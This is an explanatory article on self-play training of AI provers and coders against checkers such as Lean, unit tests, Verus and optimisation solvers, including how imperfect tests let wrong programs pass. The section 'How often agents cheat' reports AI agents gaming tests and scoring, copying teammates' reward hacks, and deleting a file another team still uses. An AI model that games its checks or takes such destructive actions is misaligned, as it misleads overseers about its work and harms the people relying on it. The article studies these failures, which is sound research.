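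After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. The larger model had four attempts at each problem and no further training, while the smaller one was trained on the same problems, using about 1,900 generations per target. The result shows that extensive training on a particular set of problems can make up for size on that set, but not that the smaller model is a better prover in general.

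Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone had not solved after 4 million generations. This is a fairer measure of what self-play added, though self-play had twice as many generations.

The guide also depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues inspected problems from a long trial run and revised the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The guide did not learn during training, and they expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that does.

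*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems form a well-connected network and the proposer moves between related ones. But here too, the theorems need not be useful, since a prover could increase the count forever with x + 1 = 1 + x, x + 2 = 2 + x and so on. Real proposers tend to produce artificially complex theorems of little importance, so Chen and Li add a measure of diversity.

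### The results of autumn 2026

The most famous result checked in Lean is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It has 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

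*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

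People can therefore be confident in the proof before they understand it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 hypotheses from the argument without proving them. A proof doesn't have to be clear or short for Lean to accept it. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had already guessed that most of the original would turn out to be unnecessary.

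The proof was a collaboration between a mathematician and Claude. According to Alpöge, the mathematician chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided the work towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then supplied many of the surprising steps. There appears to be no public description of how Anthropic trained the model for this work, so the proof is not evidence for self-play.

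Some other large Lean projects checked theorems that mathematicians had already proved. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. Axiom, an AI company, announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. These projects test whether AI can fill in every detail of an enormous argument, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis also required a new argument.

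The classification shows that even checking whether a theorem is stated correctly can be hard. Its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is the proof by Axiom's system, because the theorem would be false if the list were missing a group. But a definition that accidentally included too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is weaker evidence against that kind of mistake.

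A Lean file may also prove less than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, about 38 had files that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the files covered everything.

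*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can become extremely capable when a computer can check the result. It doesn't show how much of that ability came from training against a checker, or whether such training could continue without people choosing the problems.

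### Which failures remain

An exact checker removes the false passes that affect training on code. It also prevents the proposer's simplest trick in Self-play SWE-RL, writing a test that passes at random, because a proposer in Lean writes only the statement and has no control over the kernel. The proposer could still set problems that the solver can solve only by a lucky guess, and the kernel would correctly accept those proofs.

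Drift remains because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. In terms of the information argument, the kernel provides information about what follows from the axioms, but not about which consequences matter to mathematicians. In these experiments, information about what matters came from collections of human-written problems and from the researchers' instructions to the guide.

An exact checker also does not ensure that the model practises at the right level. In Dong and Ma's experiment, the checker rejected nearly all of the 2.5 million proofs, and the model learned nothing from the rejections. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the opponent is equally strong. A theorem prover needs a supply of problems it can only just solve, and the longest self-play runs so far have levelled off even when the model could write its own problems.

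## Tests and proofs as judges of programs

Most programmers run a program on a few inputs and accept it if the results match what they expected, instead of writing a proof. Most self-play systems for code do the same. This is a much weaker check than the rules of Go, because the tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are 2^128 different lists of four 32-bit numbers, and the three tests for `median` include none of them. Few programs can be tested completely the way AlphaDev's sorting routines could.

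### How many passes are false

Let q be the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass the tests anyway. If correct programs always pass, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose all correct programs pass a set of tests, but so do 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of 1,000 attempts at a task are correct, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the programs that pass are correct. If only 1% of the attempts are correct, 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the share falls to about 17%.

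| Correct attempts, q | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The same tests are much less reliable on hard tasks, because wrong programs far outnumber correct ones. If only 1% of programs are correct (q = 1%), the tests would have to pass no more than about 0.1% of wrong programs (f) for 90% of passes to be genuine.

Tests that pass wrong programs are a problem for self-play, which rewards proposers for tasks that the solver often fails. Under Absolute Zero's reward, a task that the solver can't do at all should earn the proposer nothing. But if the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, at least one of eight attempts will pass about a third of the time, and the proposer's average reward is 1 − 0.05 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.29. If they pass 25%, the same impossible task earns an average of 0.65, which is about the highest available. The proposer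 can therefore earn as much from impossible tasks with bad tests as from solvable tasks of the right difficulty.

### Trying until something passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that imperfect tests limit how much it helps to keep generating programs for a hard task until one passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but on any one task the first program to pass is correct with the probability given by the formula above, however many attempts came before it.

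Researchers had each model write at least 200 programs for every task in HumanEval, then ran the programs that passed the original tests through the more thorough tests of HumanEval+. Weaker models produced more false passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the more thorough ones. Some of these models were so unreliable that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. In one false pass, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not reveal the error because they contained only whole numbers.

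The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent, because the easy tasks finish first. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, and a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing. After one attempt at each task, about 13% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model continues until every task has a pass, 44% are wrong.

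When mistakes are harmful, giving up early can be better. If a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −4, accepting a program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With f = 5%, that requires q to be above about 17%. With these values, Stroebl and colleagues found that none of the four Llama and Code Llama models they examined should make more than five attempts. Those models are now very old, and current ones would find the HumanEval tasks easy, but the ceiling still applies to whatever tasks current models find hard.

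### Random errors and repeated errors

Models can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards in training, such as passes given to incorrect programs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python tasks while randomly corrupting some of its rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards. At 30%, it finished within about two points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

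*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this tolerance with a single number,

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

If a judge rejects a fifth of correct answers and accepts a fifth of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so training still favours them, but more slowly. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the boundary at J = 0, as the theory predicts.

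Errors in real test suites are systematic rather than random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. The paper cites an audit of two public benchmarks for reinforcement learning on code, which found that between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These percentages don't measure f, because they include any task that accepts even one wrong program, however rarely a model would write it.

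To see why repetition matters, suppose 2% of a model's `median` programs are correct and 10% return the upper of the two middle values when the list has even length. The other 88% fail every test. About 10% of the wrong programs pass. *Rate or Fate?* treats training as a kind of natural selection among recurring types of answer. In a simple version, a type with share x and average reward r grows at the rate

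x(r − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of all the answers. The table compares the actual tests with a verifier that passes each wrong program at random about 10% of the time.

| Type of program | Before training | After training, random errors | After training, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 100% | 17% |
| Upper middle value | 10% | 0% | 83% |
| Other | 88% | 0% | 0% |

When the errors repeat, the first two types always earn the same reward. Both grow at the expense of the third, but there are still five flawed programs for each correct one. Once the third type is gone, every attempt passes and the model has nothing more to learn from the task.

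Both verifiers start with the same f and the same J, so average error rates can't distinguish them. Plesner and colleagues also conclude that the overall rate doesn't determine what a model learns. The outcome may be better in practice than in this example, because a model trains on many tasks, and the tests for other tasks may penalize the same careless habit.

### How often agents cheat

An agent with access to a computer may be able to change the tests or interfere with the scoring, so Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before evaluating a repair.

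The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks, and its definition of cheating includes more than false passes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that has to free up storage deletes a large file another team is still using.

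OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the low scores suggest that developers can make cheating rare in a finished model. They don't measure how often cheating earned rewards during training.

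Even rare cheating can matter on hard tasks. If a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats successfully in 0.8%, 44% of its passes come from cheating.

Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Many agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

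Vaid did not study training, but the copying is a concern for any system that shows a model earlier successes. AlphaEvolve, for example, puts high-scoring programs from its database into the prompt, so a single incorrect program that passes evaluation could influence many later attempts.

### Self-play on verified Rust

Programs can have machine-checked proofs too, much like theorems in Lean. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a self-play system for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. Each exercise is a formal specification, such as this one for a function that finds the largest number in a list:

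```rust
fn largest(xs: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
    requires xs.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < xs.len() ==> xs[k] <= m,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < xs.len() && xs[k] == m,
```

The `requires` line states what the function may assume, here that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines state that no element is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. The solver has to write the program and enough of a proof for Verus to confirm that the `ensures` conditions hold for every non-empty list. If the program loops through the list, the proof includes an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Here it would be that m is the largest element seen so far.

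Verus accepts a program only if it meets the specification, barring bugs in Verus itself, so f is zero. But it also rejects some correct programs because their proofs lack a necessary hint. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because no general method for analysing programs can accept every correct one and reject every wrong one. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on successes, because penalising failures would sometimes penalise correct code.

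#### The loop

The system starts with a pool of specifications and repeats four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification in the pool, and Verus checks them.
2. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the verified programs, with at most one program for each specification.
3. The system labels each specification by its solve rate s: easy if s is at least 0.8, medium from 0.2 up to 0.8, hard if it is lower but above zero, and impossible if s = 0.
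4. The proposer sees 12 labelled specifications, three of each kind, and writes a new one at a requested level of difficulty. The system removes duplicates and specifications that don't compile, and adds the rest to the pool.

The proposer's weights never change, so it adapts only through its examples and their labels, which change as the solver improves. It controls difficulty loosely. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at specifications intended to be easy, 45% at those intended to be medium and 36% at those intended to be hard.

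#### The results

Wilf and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights, and the main experiment took about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. They used three sets of specifications, all derived from problems written by people: Dafny2Verus (274 specifications), a version of MBPP (78) and a version of HumanEval (85). In one setup, they started the loop from the same specifications they would test the model on, without showing it any human solutions. In the other, they started from Dafny2Verus and tested on the other two sets. The table shows the share of specifications the model solved in one attempt.

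| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier method using prompts alone | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Trained on the test specifications, no new ones | 34.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Self-play from the test specifications | 65.6% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Trained on Dafny2Verus, no new ones | – | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play from Dafny2Verus | – | 25.3% | 16.2% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" refers to the rise from 3.8% to 36.8% on MBPP. This comparison overstates the benefit of self-play, because 3.8% is worse than prompting alone achieved. Training on only 78 specifications gave the model very few successes to learn from. When both methods started from Dafny2Verus, the gains from exercises the model wrote for itself were still large. Self-play was 2.3 times as successful on MBPP and 1.5 times as successful on HumanEval.

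The gains also held when the model had ten attempts at each problem. On MBPP, self-play from the test specifications solved 53.7% of problems, compared with 22.6% for training without new specifications. Ten attempts are too few to show whether the model could now solve problems that had been out of its reach. Chae and colleagues tested this for Absolute Zero with hundreds of attempts.

#### More questions and more rounds

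Performance kept rising as the proposer wrote more specifications. Increasing the number per round from 1,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 22.3% to 44.3%, or about 4.4 points per doubling, and the HumanEval score from 13.9% to 26.3%. In both cases the loop had started from the test specifications.

The results were less consistent when the loop started from Dafny2Verus. Going from 4,000 specifications per round to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%, even though the judge was exact. The new specifications may have been too unlike the HumanEval ones to help, just as unrealistic bugs can be poor practice for real repairs.

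Spreading the same number of specifications over more rounds helped too. With 1,000 in total, the model scored 21.0% on Dafny2Verus after one round and 42.3% after five. A single round with 4,000 specifications gave only 28.0%. This suggests that it helps to write new specifications after seeing what the solver can do. But the solver attempts the whole pool again in every round, so five rounds also use more compute than one.

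#### Without the proof checker

Wilf and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No checking of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Same examples in every proposer prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Checking the model's attempts mattered by far the most. A model trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, did about as well on MBPP as one that never wrote new specifications, and did worse on HumanEval. Varied examples mattered more than difficulty labels on two of the three sets, perhaps because they led to about two and a half times as many distinct specifications.

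The experiment compares proof checking with no checking, but not with unit tests on the same exercises, so it can't show how much of the benefit requires a proof. Models tolerate random errors well, so a good test suite might have produced much of the same benefit.

### What a proof leaves open

Verus guarantees that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not express the intended behavior. If the last line of the specification for `largest` were missing, a program could return 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, for every list. No element exceeds it, so Verus would accept the proof.

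A specification can also assume too much. If the specification for `median` required a list of odd length, the program that mishandles even-length lists would be provably correct. Contradictory assumptions are as dangerous here as in Lean, because any program would meet the specification. Wilf and colleagues describe their filter as checking that specifications are logically consistent. But the filter has Verus assume that some program meets the specification, so contradictory assumptions should get through.

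Weak specifications do limited harm during self-play. If a specification accepts a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, that program is a correct answer to the exercise as set, so the model still learns valid Rust and valid proofs from it. AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems for the same reason.

When a person needs a program, somebody has to write a specification that captures its purpose. These benchmarks supply the specification, so they don't measure whether a model can write one. A payroll program could have a flawless proof that it deducts 20% tax, even though the country's rate is 22%. It could also take a week to run, since specifications like the one above don't mention running time.

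A specification is often easier to check than a program. A fast sorting routine may be long and intricate, but its specification only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. People can review that specification once and then accept any program that meets it, however strange the code. This works best when the program's purpose is simple to state and rarely changes. A complete specification for payroll would include the tax rules, so it might be nearly as long as the program and need revising whenever the law changed.

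### Programs and tests that check each other

If nobody has written a specification or reliable tests, a model can write tests as well as programs, but its tests may be wrong too. CURE, a 2025 system, trains a model to write both, using about 4,500 problems with trusted tests. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a collection of programs and a collection of tests together while the model works on a problem, without using trusted tests or training the model.

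CoSPlay runs every program on every test and counts the passes. It replaces programs that fail every test and rewrites the test with the fewest passes, ignoring tests that no program passes. Then, from the tests that at least one program fails, it picks the one with the most passes and asks the model to fix the programs that fail it. It also replaces tests that all programs pass or all fail, because they don't help to choose between programs. If several programs are still tied at the end, CoSPlay picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs on new inputs.

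Suppose the model writes five `median` programs, three of them correct. Program D returns the upper middle value, and program E does the same but forgets to sort. The model also writes three tests, the last of which is wrong:

| Test | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 | The three correct ones, D |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5 | The three correct ones |
| `[5, 6]` gives 6 | D, E |

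The wrong test has the least support, so CoSPlay rewrites it. If the rewritten test expects 5.5, the three correct programs pass every test and D passes only one.

If three of the programs made D's mistake and only two were correct, two programs would pass the correct test for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and three would pass the wrong test for `[5, 6]`. CoSPlay would then rewrite the correct test and ask the model to "fix" the two correct programs so that they return 6. The method assumes that correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones differ, which fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. R-Zero's majority answers have the same weakness.

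On average across four sets of contest-style problems, though, CoSPlay raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.1% to 33.2%, roughly matching CURE's trained model of the same size. The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. Applying CoSPlay to CURE's model improved that model's results by a further 5.7%. Like AlphaEvolve, CoSPlay leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these gains don't carry over to the next problem.

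### Exact solvers for optimisation problems

Software can find the exact best answer to some problems. For example, a company might want the most profitable production plan given its staff and materials. Once someone writes the goal and the limits as equations, a program such as Gurobi can compute that plan. The hard part for a language model is turning a description of the problem into equations.

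Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, train a model on this task with a system called OPT-Zero. The proposer describes a practical problem and writes equations for it, with code to solve them. Gurobi computes the optimum from these equations. The solver sees only the description and has to write its own equations and code. It gets the highest reward when its optimum is within 1% of the one from the proposer's equations, and partial credit for answers that at least run.

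The proposer's reward depends on whether its problem is valid, whether its own code finds the right optimum, and how the problem is structured. Problems score better if their constraints involve several quantities at once, and the system adjusts the structure it rewards to match problems that are currently moderately hard for the solver. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

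After 15 rounds of self-play, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 90.3% of the questions in six benchmarks. StepORLM, which had trained on 50,000 annotated examples, scored 90.4%, but it did much better on the set of complex problems, scoring 77.5% against 58.6%.

Without proposer training, OPT-Zero scored 84.3%, six points lower than with it. Training the proposer helped much less in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL. One likely reason is that OPT-Zero's proposer has to write correct equations and code for each problem it sets, so it practises the skill being tested.

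Gurobi's answer is exact only for the equations it receives. Suppose the proposer describes a bakery that earns 3 for a loaf and 4 for a cake, with eight hours of work available. A loaf takes one hour and a cake takes two. The description also limits sales to five loaves, but the proposer leaves this limit out of the equations. Gurobi then returns eight loaves as the best plan, for a profit of 24. A solver that correctly reads the description answers 20, from four loaves and two cakes, and loses reward for it.

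OPT-Zero discards problems that the solver never gets right, which should remove many such mismatches. But if some attempts overlook the same limit, OPT-Zero keeps the problem and training rewards the oversight. Comparing only the optimum can also let wrong solutions pass. If the bakery could sell up to ten loaves, a solver that ignored this limit would still answer 24 and earn full credit, because eight hours is only enough for eight loaves.
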